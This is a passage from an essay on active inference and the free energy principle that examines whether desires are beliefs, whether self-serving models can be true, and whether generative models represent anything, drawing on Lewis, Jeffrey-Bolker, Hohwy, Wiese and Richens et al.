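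Some of the principle's proponents now describe the models in Humean terms. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), which Friston co-authored, states that active inference "explicitly preserves" the structure of belief and desire. It treats the agent's estimates of hidden states as beliefs and its prior preferences over observations as desires. An agent can then believe that it is in one state while wanting an observation it does not yet have. Wilson and colleagues still write preferences as prior probabilities, so they accept that every motivating state is a distribution, but they do not conclude that desires are ordinary beliefs.

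### Why a mismatch should matter

Even a separate preference distribution may not explain the urge to act. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, discuss an account by Ryan Smith and colleagues in which the strength of a desire is the size of the mismatch between a person's present situation and the future they prefer. If one person strongly prefers to be eating ice cream, another weakly prefers it and a third has no interest in it, the first has the largest mismatch and so is the most motivated. Kiverstein and colleagues ask why someone couldn't have a large mismatch and feel no urge to do anything about it.

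Their answer is affect, by which they mean a basic lack of indifference to one's own existence rather than just passing emotions. They start from what Micah Allen and Manos Tsakiris call "first priors", highly precise expectations about the conditions the body needs, such as a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5°C. When the body departs from these conditions, the person feels bad and is ready to act.

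Bodily needs can't explain why people go climbing without ropes, so Kiverstein and colleagues extend first priors to cover a person's habits, skills and way of life. On this view, drinking coffee every morning can be part of who someone is. They also propose that feelings help set precision. Changes in arousal, such as a faster heartbeat, help the brain track how uncertain its situation is. Good feelings indicate that its plans have been working better than expected, and bad feelings lead it to rely less on planning and more on habit.

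On this account, the situation itself, rather than a picture of a desired outcome, often moves people to act. When a stranger steps into a lift and stands too close, you move back without first forming the goal of being a metre away. Kiverstein and colleagues call the space behind you an "inviting affordance", a possibility for action that attracts you. Someone in a gallery likewise steps towards or away from a painting until they can see it well. Kiverstein and colleagues describe both movements as attempts to get a better grip on the situation.

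This describes skilled and unreflective behaviour well. It works less well for a person who wants to give up coffee. Their habit, and so their first priors, favour another cup, as does the coffee machine's invitation, but their desire opposes both. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that people can change their habits, and a wider commitment to health could also count as part of the person's way of life. But then the person's first priors conflict, and something must determine which one prevails.

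It is also unclear whether affect answers the question about ice cream. In the mathematical models, a mismatch leads to action because the modeller has defined action that way, but in a real animal the connection depends on its nervous system. Saying that the mismatch moves the person because it matters to them helps only if we can specify "mattering" independently of being moved. Kiverstein and colleagues could point to measurable changes in heart rate and hormones. But their account doesn't settle whether desires are beliefs, because they agree that one can model desires as mismatches with precise predictions and only add a claim about how such predictions come to motivate.

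### Lewis on desire as belief

Decision theory, which studies how rational agents combine probabilities with values, has a well-known result on a related question. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a 1996 sequel, the philosopher David Lewis asked whether wanting something could be the same as believing that it would be good. For any proposition A, let A° be the proposition that A would be good. On a scale from 0 to 1, the thesis he considered is

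V(A) = P(A°)

In words, the value an agent gives to A equals the probability it gives to A being good. Lewis showed that this equation can't keep holding as a rational agent learns, except in trivial cases.

The proof depends on the definition of V(A) as the average value of the different ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Learning that A is true doesn't change this average, because the calculation already assumes A. If the equation still holds after the agent learns A, then the probability that A is good must stay the same. So A and A° have to be statistically independent, and remain so whatever else the agent learns.

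Other evidence can easily destroy independence. Suppose you give a probability of ½ to snow tomorrow and ½ to the proposition that snow would be good, and treat the two as independent, so that each of the four combinations has a probability of ¼. You then learn that at least one of the two propositions is true, which rules out the combination in which it doesn't snow and snow would be bad. The probability that snow would be good rises to ⅔. But the ways in which it could snow are all still possible, and their relative probabilities haven't changed, so the value of snow is still ½ and no longer equals the probability that snow would be good.

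Junker and colleagues cite Lewis for the broader idea that desires are contingent or, as he puts it, that "any values can go with any credences". Lewis's equation links wanting snow to believing that snow would be good, whereas the identity thesis links it to expecting that it will snow, so his theorem doesn't directly refute the thesis.

There is a simpler argument against the identity thesis. If you think there is a 20% chance of snow and then see it falling, your probability of snow rises to 1, but your view of how desirable snow is need not change. So the strength of a desire can't in general equal the probability the agent currently assigns to what it desires.

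A defender can respond that the relevant distribution is a stubborn prior or a preference distribution, which doesn't change when snow starts to fall. This avoids both the simple argument and any version of Lewis's, since they assume that the agent revises its beliefs in response to evidence. But responding to evidence is also what makes something a belief in the ordinary sense, so this defence gives up the feature that made the identity thesis surprising.

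### Trading probability against value

Another result from decision theory better supports the idea that belief and desire are hard to separate. In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in which agents have preferences between propositions, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out its foundations. In this theory, even if we know all of an agent's preferences, more than one combination of probabilities and values may fit them.

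Suppose an agent considers two worlds equally likely and gives them values of 1 and -1. We can redescribe this agent by multiplying each world's probability by 1 + 0.5u, where u is its value, and dividing its value by the same number. The first world then has a probability of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and a value of 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. The second has a probability of 0.25 and a value of -2. In both descriptions, the agent prefers the first world to the second, and the probability-weighted average of their values is zero.

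The method also works when there are many worlds. If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, we rescale them. A proposition that had an average value of V then has a value of V / (1 + 0.5V), which increases with V, so the order of preferences stays the same. If food has a value of 1 and no food a value of -1, the hungry animal's choice between staying and leaving shows how this changes its forecasts.

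| | Original description | Redescription |
|---|---|---|
| Value of food | 1 | 0.67 |
| Value of no food | -1 | -2 |
| Forecast of food if it stays | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Forecast of food if it leaves | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Average value of staying | -0.80 | -1.33 |
| Average value of leaving | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The animal leaves whether it has accurate forecasts and a moderate dislike of hunger, or optimistic forecasts and a dread of hunger, so we can't tell from its preferences alone which it has. This is awkward for Humeans who think that beliefs and desires are simply whatever best explains an agent's choices.

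Even so, the result gives limited support to the identity thesis. Each description still contains two quantities, just as a map needs two coordinates however we turn its axes. The trade is possible only if 1 + 0.5u is positive for every world, so it would fail here if any world had a value of -2 or lower. If values had neither an upper nor a lower limit, no trade of this kind would be possible. Evidence other than preferences can also help us choose between the descriptions. If the animal stays on 100 separate days and finds food on ten of them, the forecast of 0.10 is accurate and the forecast of 0.25 is not.

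Abram Demski's 2018 post *Probability is real, and value is complex* represents the result geometrically. Each proposition is an arrow on a graph, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability multiplied by its value as the vertical coordinate. The agent prefers arrows with a greater slope. In the two-world example, the arrows end at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, -0.5), and the redescription moves them to (0.75, 0.5) and (0.25, -0.5). The slopes change, but their order stays the same. Demski speaks of rotating the arrows, although this change is a shear because it moves their tips only horizontally. The picture treats probability and value as two aspects of one object, and an agent's preferences don't determine how to divide that object between them.

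Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, extend the idea to agents that make a series of choices. They describe a decision problem by how likely each possible history is, how good it is and how the agent combines these into a single score. When the score is an ordinary average, probability and value play symmetric roles in it, so one can change both without changing the agent's preferences. They call this "object duality" and regard Jeffrey and Bolker's result as one instance of it.

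Probabilities and values can also be swapped directly. Suppose the hungry animal has a 0.6 chance of food if it leaves, and values food at 9 and no food at 1. The average value of leaving is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8. The average is the same if we treat 0.9 and 0.1 as the probabilities and 6 and 4 as the values. Being able to write a desire as a probability distribution therefore doesn't show that desires are beliefs, because the same reasoning would show that beliefs are desires, since a belief can be written as a set of values.

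The swapped description also has the odd consequence that the animal's choice to leave or stay changes how good food is but not how likely it is. In the original description, the choice changes only how likely food is. The arithmetic works equally well for both, but only the original fits the ordinary idea of acting on the world.

Active inference relies on a further version of object duality, in which the modeller turns values into probabilities by exponentiating them. Rosas and colleagues show that maximising average value is then equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of these probabilities, so the modeller can write preferences as priors without changing what the agent does. They present their framework as neutral between active inference and ordinary reinforcement learning, and leave aside the claim that all perception and action is really inference.

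The equivalence is exact only for scores that are simple averages. The risk term in expected free energy also depends on the entropy of the forecast, which is why the hungry animal slightly preferred a gamble to certain food. An agent that tries to match a preferred distribution can therefore behave differently from one that maximises a set of values. An experimenter could in principle find out which description fits an animal better, so the choice between them is partly empirical.

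### Goals and beliefs about the future

Steven Byrnes, a critic of the free energy principle, and Roman Leventov, who replied to him, argued over similar questions on an online forum, including whether goals are just beliefs about the future.

Whether desire is a kind of belief depends on which belief is meant. Take a student who wants to pass an exam but expects to fail. Her goal can't be the belief that she will pass, because she doesn't have that belief. She could believe that she would pass if she studied without wanting to pass, so that belief isn't enough to give her the goal. Her goal might be the high probability that her preference distribution gives to passing. She can have that without expecting to pass, but it is a belief only in the technical sense.

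The claim is more plausible for decisions. Once the student has firmly decided to study tonight, she normally expects to do it, and her expectation is reasonable because the decision will help make it true. The prediction that brings about an arm movement is similar. But before she decides, she has to compare an evening of study with an evening off, and she can't choose between them just by forecasting how each would turn out. A classmate with the same forecasts who doesn't mind failing might go to the cinema.

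## Whether a model that serves its agent can be true

An agent that keeps its preferences separate from its forecasts may still forecast poorly. Evolution and learning kept its model because it was useful, and a useful model might be false. Bruineberg and colleagues write that if the brain is a scientist, it is a "crooked and fraudulent" one. This scientist is committed to the theory "I am alive", gives competing theories no fair chance, and manipulates the experiment until it gets the result it wanted. They add that no other kind of scientist could survive in a changeable world.

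Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of a person falling downstairs. The person could predict the whole fall correctly, including the broken neck, and so make very few prediction errors. They argue that the brain instead has to treat the fall as highly unlikely, whatever the senses report, and do all it can to return to standing, which it treats as more likely.

But a brain can treat falls as unlikely in general and still recognise one when it happens. Suppose it assigns falling a probability of 1 in 10,000 at any moment, and the sensations of a fall are a million times more probable during a fall than at other times. Once it has those sensations, it should assign falling a probability of about 99%. The person needs that belief to grab the banister, and also needs to be right about where the banister is. The brain is biased about how the fall should end, but it can still be accurate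 about whether the person is falling.

### From useful to false

One could argue that the models agents actually have are false, because selection and learning keep a model if it helps its agent persist, and a false model sometimes helps more than a true one.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because "sometimes" supports only the weaker claim that a model may be false somewhere. The stronger claim requires that false models usually help more than true ones. This is implausible for banisters, since someone who misjudges a banister's position by 30 centimetres will miss it when they reach for it. It is more plausible when the truth is hard to learn, when nothing the agent does depends on it, or when the error itself helps the agent.

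### A false model with more evidence

These agents maximise model evidence. When their beliefs match the posterior, the logarithm of that evidence equals accuracy minus complexity, so a slightly false model can have higher evidence than a true one if it is simpler.

Suppose a coin has a 0.55 probability of landing heads, and 20 throws give 11 heads. One model fixes the probability of heads at 0.5. Another starts with a uniform prior over all probabilities from 0 to 1. The table gives each model's score, in nats, for the exact sequence of throws.

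| Model | Accuracy | Complexity | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | -13.86 | 0 | -13.86 |
| The coin may have any bias | -14.23 | 0.85 | -15.08 |

The fair-coin model is false, and the flexible model includes the true bias. Yet the throws favour the fair-coin model by a factor of about 3.4, because the flexible model spreads its probability over many biases, such as 0.05 and 0.95, that fit the throws very badly.

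Evidence does not penalise truth. A model that was certain of 0.55 from the start would have a log evidence of -13.76 and narrowly beat the fair-coin model, but choosing it would require already knowing the bias. The flexible model can also overtake the fair-coin model with enough data. With 110 heads in 200 throws, the fair-coin model is still ahead, at -138.6 against -140.1. With 1,100 heads in 2,000 throws, the flexible model leads by -1,379.9 to -1,386.3, which makes its evidence more than 600 times greater. Whether an animal's model improves on the convenient falsehood that the coin is fair depends on how many throws the animal sees.

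In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston accepts that there is "no truth pointing" in this kind of inference, and suggests that simplifying approximations may be part of self-evidencing. *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* (2020) similarly treats complexity as the difference between an accurate model and an adaptive one. But it defines "adaptive" as minimising free energy, so this doesn't establish that simple models help anything survive. The coin example isn't about self-interest either, because anyone with limited data has a reason to prefer simple models. A statistician with no stake in the coin would rank the two models in the same order.

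### Errors that make movement possible

Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, defends a stronger claim, that some errors help their agent because they are errors. He starts from distinctions drawn by Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett. A cheap watch that loses ten seconds a day is good enough for most purposes, but the error isn't what makes it useful. A car's convex mirror makes other cars look further away than they are, a tolerable by-product of its wide view. Wiese looks instead for misrepresentations that are reliably useful in themselves.

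His candidate is the brain's estimate of how precise its sensory signals are just before a movement. If the brain must discount the signals from a motionless arm before someone can reach for a pencil, it has to lower this estimate however clear the signals are. The estimate is then too low, but the person couldn't start the movement otherwise.

Wiese sets aside the prediction that the arm is already moving, although it looks more plainly false than the example he chooses. The movement soon makes the prediction true, so it may be closer to a desire than to a mistaken belief. The cold animal's overestimate of its own temperature raises the same difficulty.

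The precision estimate might also be a switch that turns sensation off during movement, in which case it wouldn't represent anything and couldn't be false. Wiese answers with the force-matching experiments, in which people trying to match a force press too hard with their own finger but match it well when they control a robot with a joystick. Since they can still feel the pressure from their finger, the brain must have turned the signal down without turning it off, which is good evidence that the weight given to sensation comes in degrees. But varying by degrees doesn't make the weight a representation, so Wiese still needs a reason to regard it as an estimate of noise.

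He also has to show that active inference explains movement better than its rivals do, so he turns to research on tickling. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and her colleagues had people tickle themselves using a robot. When the robot disturbed or delayed their movements, the touch felt more ticklish, apparently because it had become harder to predict. George Van Doorn and his colleagues later ran a similar experiment in which the participants didn't notice the disturbances, and found no increase in ticklishness. When they told a second group to watch for disturbances, touch from an outside source felt no more ticklish than self-produced touch.

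Van Doorn and his colleagues concluded that what matters is whether people attend to the tickle. This fits active inference, which explains attention as an increase in estimated precision. But the evidence is indirect, because it consists largely of null results and nobody measured a precision estimate.

People with schizophrenia reproduce a force more accurately than others do, so they seem to turn their sensations down less. Simulations by Brown and colleagues suggest that this might lead to false beliefs about what causes those sensations. A simulated subject that kept its sensory precision high could still move if it also made its predictions more precise. It then judged its sensations more accurately, but falsely inferred that an outside force was pushing against it. If the simulation is a fair guide, a brain may have to tolerate an error in one part of its model to avoid a worse one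 elsewhere.

Even if Wiese is right, his argument concerns only a brief error about one quantity. A person can underestimate how clear the signals from their arm are and still have an accurate idea of where the pencil is and what will happen if they drop it.

### Learning only what the task requires

An agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions are a larger part of its model. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, tested how accurate these beliefs need to be. They simulated an agent loosely based on a bacterium that looks for the source of a chemical. At each step it senses only whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing. It can then "run" one unit forward or "tumble" to face a random new direction. Its whole model consists of beliefs about how running and tumbling change what it senses, with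 no map or representation of its own position.

Each agent learned under one of four strategies. Some sought the sensations they preferred, which were rising concentrations, some sought information about the effects of their actions, some sought both by minimising expected free energy, and some acted at random. Tschantz and colleagues trained 300 models for each combination of strategy and training length. They then tested each agent for 1,000 steps, starting 400 units from the source. During the test, all the agents chose actions by minimising expected free energy, so any difference in performance came from what they had learned. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each model with one that had unlimited experience of every action in every state.

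| What the agent looked for while learning | Accuracy of its model | Agents that approached the source after 4,000 steps of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred sensations and information | Lower than for information alone | All |
| Information only | Highest | All |
| Nothing (random actions) | As high as for information alone | All |
| Preferred sensations only | Lowest | 64% |

The agents that looked for both needed the fewest steps to learn to find the source, but had significantly less accurate models than the random agents. Because they spent most of their time running towards the source, they learned a lot about that and little about anything else. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preference, the agents became good at running away from the source instead.

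These models were inaccurate mainly about situations that their agents rarely met. Suppose an agent's predictions are off by 0.02 when it runs towards the source and by 0.30 in each of the three other combinations of action and situation. If it spends 94% of its time running towards the source, its average error is about 0.04. If it spends equal time on all four, its average error is 0.23. Tschantz and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in agents that looked only for preferred sensations, which had the least accurate models overall but were the best at predicting the results of their own choices.

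Those agents also show how a self-serving model can go wrong. Of the agents that looked only for preferred sensations, 36% never learned to approach the source, even after 10,000 steps of training. In one failure that Tschantz and colleagues examined, the agent's model predicted that tumbling was more likely than running to keep the concentration rising, so the agent tumbled continually and the model was never corrected. Adding a reward for information fixed this, because the agent eventually learned all it could from tumbling and tried running.

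Tschantz and colleagues conclude that models can support adaptive behaviour because of their inaccuracy as well as in spite of it. Their simulations support only part of this conclusion. Ignorance about irrelevant situations saved time, but the one false belief they examined about a relevant situation was disastrous. Their argument that false beliefs can help rests instead on the agent's built-in expectation that rising concentrations are likely, which they describe as false by definition. But these agents use that expectation to score the available actions, not to forecast their effects. It is therefore a preference, and a preference is not false when the world fails to match it.

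### What a demon would have to supply

Even if agents can be ignorant of whatever doesn't affect them, they might still have to be right about what does. In *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, Hohwy argues that self-serving inference can be accurate, and looks for a position on which agents are sometimes wrong but not always. His earlier *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017) examines the hardest case, updating Descartes' thought experiment about a demon that controls everything we sense.

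If a demon produced exactly the sensations that trees and trains produce, an agent's model would explain them equally well, and the agent could not find out which world it was in. Hohwy accepts that this leaves global scepticism unrefuted. Some philosophers who emphasise the body and action think that an acting creature escapes the problem, but he disagrees, because an agent learns the results of its actions only through further sensations.

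Action does help with more modest questions. Hohwy discusses an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which an observer lives inside a cube with translucent walls. Five birds outside cast shadows on one wall, and mirrors cast their shadows on another. The observer sees ten shadows moving in pairs and might guess that each pair has one cause. Elliott Sober objected that this guess already assumes that a common cause is more likely than a coincidence. An observer who could interfere with one set of shadows and see whether the other changed would have better evidence, but still couldn't rule out a demon, since a demon would also be a common cause.

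Hohwy mainly argues that an agent's actions also constrain the demon. When the agent predicts the feeling of a raised arm and acts on the prediction, the demon has to supply that feeling at the right moment. If the demon refuses, the agent's prediction errors accumulate and the agent eventually ceases to exist. So as long as the demon wants to keep its victim, it must follow the victim's actions. Hohwy compares the two to pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam, which gradually fall into step.

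He argues that something in the demon's world must therefore have the structure that the agent's model describes. Without the names, the agent's concept of an arm is of something that usually goes up when a friend appears and goes up less readily when tired or loaded. Whatever the demon uses to produce these sensations must behave that way. The agent is then right about the causal and statistical relations among the things it deals with, though it may be wrong about what those things are. A purely passive perceiver, which cannot act on its surroundings, could more easily end up with a hallucinatory model.

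Hohwy sets aside some awkward cases, including a demon that supplies the right sensations by luck. A more ordinary exception causes him more trouble. Suppose a gardener waters a plant every morning while reciting a charm, and believes the plant needs both. The plant grows as predicted, and the gardener's prediction errors stay low for years. But the gardener's model is wrong about the charm, and they won't find out unless they omit it, which their fondness for the plant discourages. Low prediction error guarantees the right causal structure only for relations the agent has tested separately, so the gardener is in a similar position to the agent that never tried running.

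### Why versatile agents need accurate models

The more kinds of things an agent needs to be able to do, the more it has to test. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent capable of reaching a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Their proof assumes that the agent is competent, not that it persists, so it doesn't depend on the free energy principle.

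Their setting is a world with a finite number of states. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. The agent sees which state it is in, and its policy determines what it does for each goal and history. A goal may require up to n steps in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and may offer alternative ways to succeed. For every goal of this size, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 - δ times the best possible chance. An observer who can see only what the agent does can then estimate every P with an error of at most

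√[2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ))]

In the proof, the agent faces choices that depend on P. Suppose a goat slips on 30% of its leaps from a wet rock. Its goal is to leap ten times and slip either at most r times or more than r times, whichever its first action commits it to. The chance of at most two slips is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than" when r is two and "at most" when r is three. An observer who sees where the choice switches can work out that the probability of slipping is about 0.3. The agent couldn't switch at the right value of r unless its policy somehow contained that information.

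For P = 0.3, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.065. This bound rises to 0.092 if the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, and falls to 0.0065 for a perfect agent with n = 10,001. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent might not have learned about the event at all. Yet a flood that comes once in a thousand crossings may be what an animal most needs to know about to survive.

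Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The models recovered from the agents' choices were still fairly accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

The theorem is consistent with the simulations of the bacterium-like agent, which had to do only one thing. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. For example, it should leap left rather than right whether the chances of safety are 60% and 50% or 90% and 10%. So an agent needs an accurate model to be versatile over long periods, but an organism with a narrow way of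 life could persist without one.

The proof also needs peculiar goals, though only a small set of them. Animals have no obvious reason to be good at slipping more than three times in ten, for example. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces this demand by using goals with just two alternatives, such as slipping on all r leaps or staying upright for s leaps. It also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that can't see which state they are in.

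In Cifuentes' extension, the goals still concern the real states of the world, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. This limits how far the result applies to active inference, where preferences are usually distributions over observations. An agent whose goals concern only its observations may not need the true probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best way to get the right observations doesn't depend on how the states change, and an observer could learn nothing about those changes from the agent's behaviour. An agent that only wants to feel full therefore falls outside the theorem. In a world where observations differ, it would probably still have to learn a good deal about how to produce that feeling, but Cifuentes leaves open how much.

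Richens and colleagues think their result supports active inference, because it replaces the assumption that agents have models with an assumption about their competence, which we can measure. That is reasonable, but the result only guarantees that the model is accurate about the effects of actions. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still misjudge how reliable its senses are, as Wiese believes people do. It also wouldn't need to know which of two things that change together causes the other. Richens and colleagues add that the model is only implicit in the agent's choices, and that they haven't shown the agent plans with it or knows what it contains.

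### Optimism and wishful seeing in people

Experiments on people can compare beliefs with the facts more directly. A bias would support the idea of the brain as a crooked scientist only if it made people's beliefs false and also benefited them.

Wiese mentions a possible case from McKay and Dennett, the high opinion that parents have of their children. In a study by Wenger and Fowers, 86% of parents rated their own child as having more good qualities than the average child, and 82% as having fewer bad ones. The more favorably parents compared their child with the average, the more satisfied they tended to be with parenting. But many of these ratings could be correct, because most children can be above average if a few are far below it. For example, if nine children score 6 and one scores 1, the average is 5.5 and nine of the ten are above it. Satisfied parents might also think well of their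 children because they are satisfied, rather than the other way around.

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people to estimate their chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events in the future, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they told the participant how common the event was for people in similar circumstances, and later asked for a new estimate. Participants changed their estimates more when the figure was better than they had expected than when it was worse.

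Critics replied that an unbiased person could produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman puts her own risk of a disease at 20% because she doesn't smoke, and believes the average risk is 30%. She learns that the average is 25%. The experimenters count this as bad news because it is above her own estimate, and they expect her estimate to rise. But the disease is rarer than she thought, so she should lower her estimate to about 17%. The experimenters would record her as ignoring bad news even though she reasoned correctly.

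Garrett and Sharot (2017) defended the original finding with three tests of its robustness in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn (2022) then tested the method on neutral events in *Optimism where there is none*. In three preregistered experiments with 300 participants in total, they still found lopsided updating, and its pattern varied with the sample and the method of analysis. Nobody has a motive to be optimistic about a neutral event, so lopsided updating alone can't demonstrate optimism. People may well be optimistic about their health, but this method is a poor test of whether they are.

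There is better evidence that wanting something can affect what people report seeing. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing*, Leong, Hughes, Wang and Zaki (2019) showed 30 people images that blended a face with a scene and asked which was stronger. Participants earned money for correct answers, but they also stood to gain or lose money from another player's bet on the image, so they had a reason to hope for one answer. They reported the hoped-for answer more often than the images warranted. Brain scans suggested that this was partly a bias in responding and partly a change in visual processing, with more activity in the areas that respond to the category they wanted to see.

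This resembles the hungry animal whose preference for food biased its perception, so that it kept searching an empty patch. But wanting to see a face couldn't change the image, and participants lost money when they answered wrongly. Their bias was self-flattering but not useful, so it doesn't support the claim that people misperceive things because it helps them.

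## Whether the model represents anything

To say that someone misjudges the position of a banister, or sees a face that isn't there, is to assume that something in them stands for the banister or the face. Representationalism about agency generalises this assumption, holding that agents act as they do because they have inner states that stand for things in the world and can be right or wrong about them. For example, a man runs to the bus stop because an inner state represents the bus as about to leave, and he runs even if the bus left five minutes ago.

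Constant and colleagues count a process as representational if it is about something else and has satisfaction conditions, meaning that it can succeed or fail depending on what that other thing is like. A self-evidencing agent's generative model seems to be about the world, because it assigns probabilities to hidden causes, but it is less clear that the model could fail.

### The argument from error

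The main challenge to representationalism here can be put as a short argument:

1. A state represents something only if it could be wrong about it.
2. A model that a theorist reads off from whatever an agent does to persist fits that agent by construction.
3. Such a model therefore can't be wrong.
4. So it doesn't represent anything.

Even committed representationalists accept something close to the first premise. Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, note that if each model represented only the hypothetical world whose structure it shares, no model could misrepresent anything, and arguably none could represent anything either. The second premise comes from the derivation that starts with persistence, which identifies the model with the agent's own long-run distribution.

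The argument applies only to models obtained in this way. If evolution and learning have built a physical structure into the animal, the argument would not apply to that structure, which might not match the world.

One reply is that error belongs to the agent's momentary estimates and not to its model. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, describes a walker with an accurate map of New York who thinks she is in Upper Manhattan when she is in Brooklyn. An animal's estimate of the current hidden state, Q(s), might be wrong in the same way even if its generative model couldn't be.

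Kiefer and Hohwy propose measuring this kind of error as the divergence of the estimate from the posterior, KL[Q(s) || P(s | o)]. In their example, someone infers whether a dog is in its pen or out for a walk. Suppose that, given the sounds from the garden, the probability that the dog is in its pen is 0.8 under the owner's model, but the owner hastily estimates it at 0.3. The divergence is then 0.58 nats, so the estimate is a misrepresentation.

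Suppose the dog is in its pen only 10% of the time when the garden sounds like this. The hasty estimate then diverges from the true frequencies by 0.15 nats, and the model's posterior diverges from them by 1.36 nats. If the owner changes the estimate to match the model's posterior, the measured misrepresentation falls to zero, but the estimate is further from the true frequencies than before.

The example shows the flaw in the reply, which makes an estimate correct only by the model's own standards. Constant and colleagues accept that "getting it right" in perception means getting it right with respect to one's own beliefs, and that an agent can reason perfectly from poor prior beliefs and still act badly. Kiefer and Hohwy also call their measure relative, and add an objective one that compares the model's posterior with the actual probabilities of the causes. Only an outside observer could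 calculate the objective measure, but they expect the relative one to track it over time because sensory input corrects the model. This is plausible for beliefs that learning can change, but less so for an optimistic prior that resists revision, or for the gardener's belief in the charm, which the gardener never tests.

The reply is even weaker for a model read off from behaviour. The derivation defines Q(s) as the posterior, so the relative measure is zero. It also defines the model as the actual long-run distribution, so the objective measure is zero too. The only errors left are those on particular occasions. If the dog is in its pen 80% of the time and the owner's estimate is 80%, the dog may still be out today. But an estimate of 80% allows for that, so the owner is mistaken only if their state means "the dog is in the pen" rather than "the dog is probably in the pen", and something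 has to determine which it means.

One answer, teleosemantics, is that a signal's content depends on its function, usually the one natural selection favoured it for. If a frog's visual signal evolved to direct its tongue at flies, the signal is wrong when the frog snaps at a pellet, even if it does so regularly. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* combines this account of individual signals with the view that the generative model as a whole resembles the world. What counts as an error then depends on the animal's ancestry, which a distribution over its present states doesn't include.

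### A map in the brain

Realists hold that the brain contains a model whose structure matches the world's, and that the animal uses this model. Hohwy, for example, writes that agents use a model of the world and of themselves to explain what they observe.

Gładziejewski defends this view against a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey, who thinks cognitive scientists use the word "representation" too freely. Ramsey asks them to show that a state does the job of a representation and isn't merely a link in a causal chain. Neurons in a frog's visual system respond to bugs and make the frog snap its tongue, but he thinks they work more like a trigger than a report that a bug is present.

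Gładziejewski answers by comparing the generative model with a map, which everyone agrees is a representation. A map has four relevant features:

- Its structure resembles the structure of the terrain. If one mark lies between two others, the corresponding building lies between the other two buildings.
- It guides action, and the action's success depends on the resemblance.
- It is detachable, so someone in Europe can use a map of Tokyo to plan a walk there.
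- Its users can detect errors, usually because they get lost or bump into things.

Gładziejewski argues that generative models have all four features. A brain's model of tigers would link a hidden variable to roars and stripes, to what tigers do when they meet people, and to how common live tigers are compared with plush ones. An animal that inferred "plush toy" when facing a live tiger would soon meet sensations it hadn't predicted. A key has to match its lock to work, but nobody thinks it represents the lock, so he requires all four features together.

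His case for resemblance includes a reviewer's suggestion that minimising prediction error necessarily makes the model match the world. That suggestion would damage his position, because a model that had to match the world couldn't misrepresent it. His other claim, that animals with poor models tend to fare badly, serves him better because it allows for poor models and an experimenter could test it.

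The psychologist and philosopher Nicoletta Orlandi objects that priors and likelihoods don't look like maps, pictures or sentences. She regards them as biases, built-in features that incline the visual system towards certain results. Kiefer and Hohwy agree that a single prior isn't a map, but they hold that the whole network of hypotheses is. They think each part of the brain's model gets its content from its place in the whole, just as a blue line on a map represents a river only because of how it relates to the other marks. *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* likewise defends representations that are models with nothing like the structure of language.

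Resemblance alone isn't enough for representation, since any two things resemble each other in some respect. Resemblance is also symmetrical, while representation isn't, since a sitter doesn't represent their portrait. Kiefer and Hohwy solve both problems by requiring the cognitive system to exploit the resemblance. They mention rats that use maps in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, to find their way through mazes. This is the right kind of evidence because a researcher can identify the maps without first deciding what the rat's behaviour as a whole must entail.

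### Two clocks on a beam

In the seventeenth century, the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fell into step. Each pendulum moves the beam slightly, and the beam's movement affects the other pendulum. Bruineberg and colleagues use the clocks to argue that what Friston calls inference may be no more than this kind of physical coupling.

A simple equation shows how it happens. Let φ be how far one clock is ahead of the pattern into which two identical clocks would settle, with a full cycle of the pendulum counted as 360°:

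dφ/dt = D - K sin φ

Here D is the difference between the clocks' own rates and K is the strength of their coupling through the beam. Suppose that, without coupling, one clock would gain 3° a minute on the other. If someone clamps the beam, K is zero and the faster clock gains a full cycle every two hours. If K is 6° a minute, the gap stops growing at 30°, where sin φ is 0.5, and the clocks then run at the same rate. If K is only 2° a minute, the coupling is too weak to keep the gap constant, and the faster clock gains a cycle about every 161 minutes.

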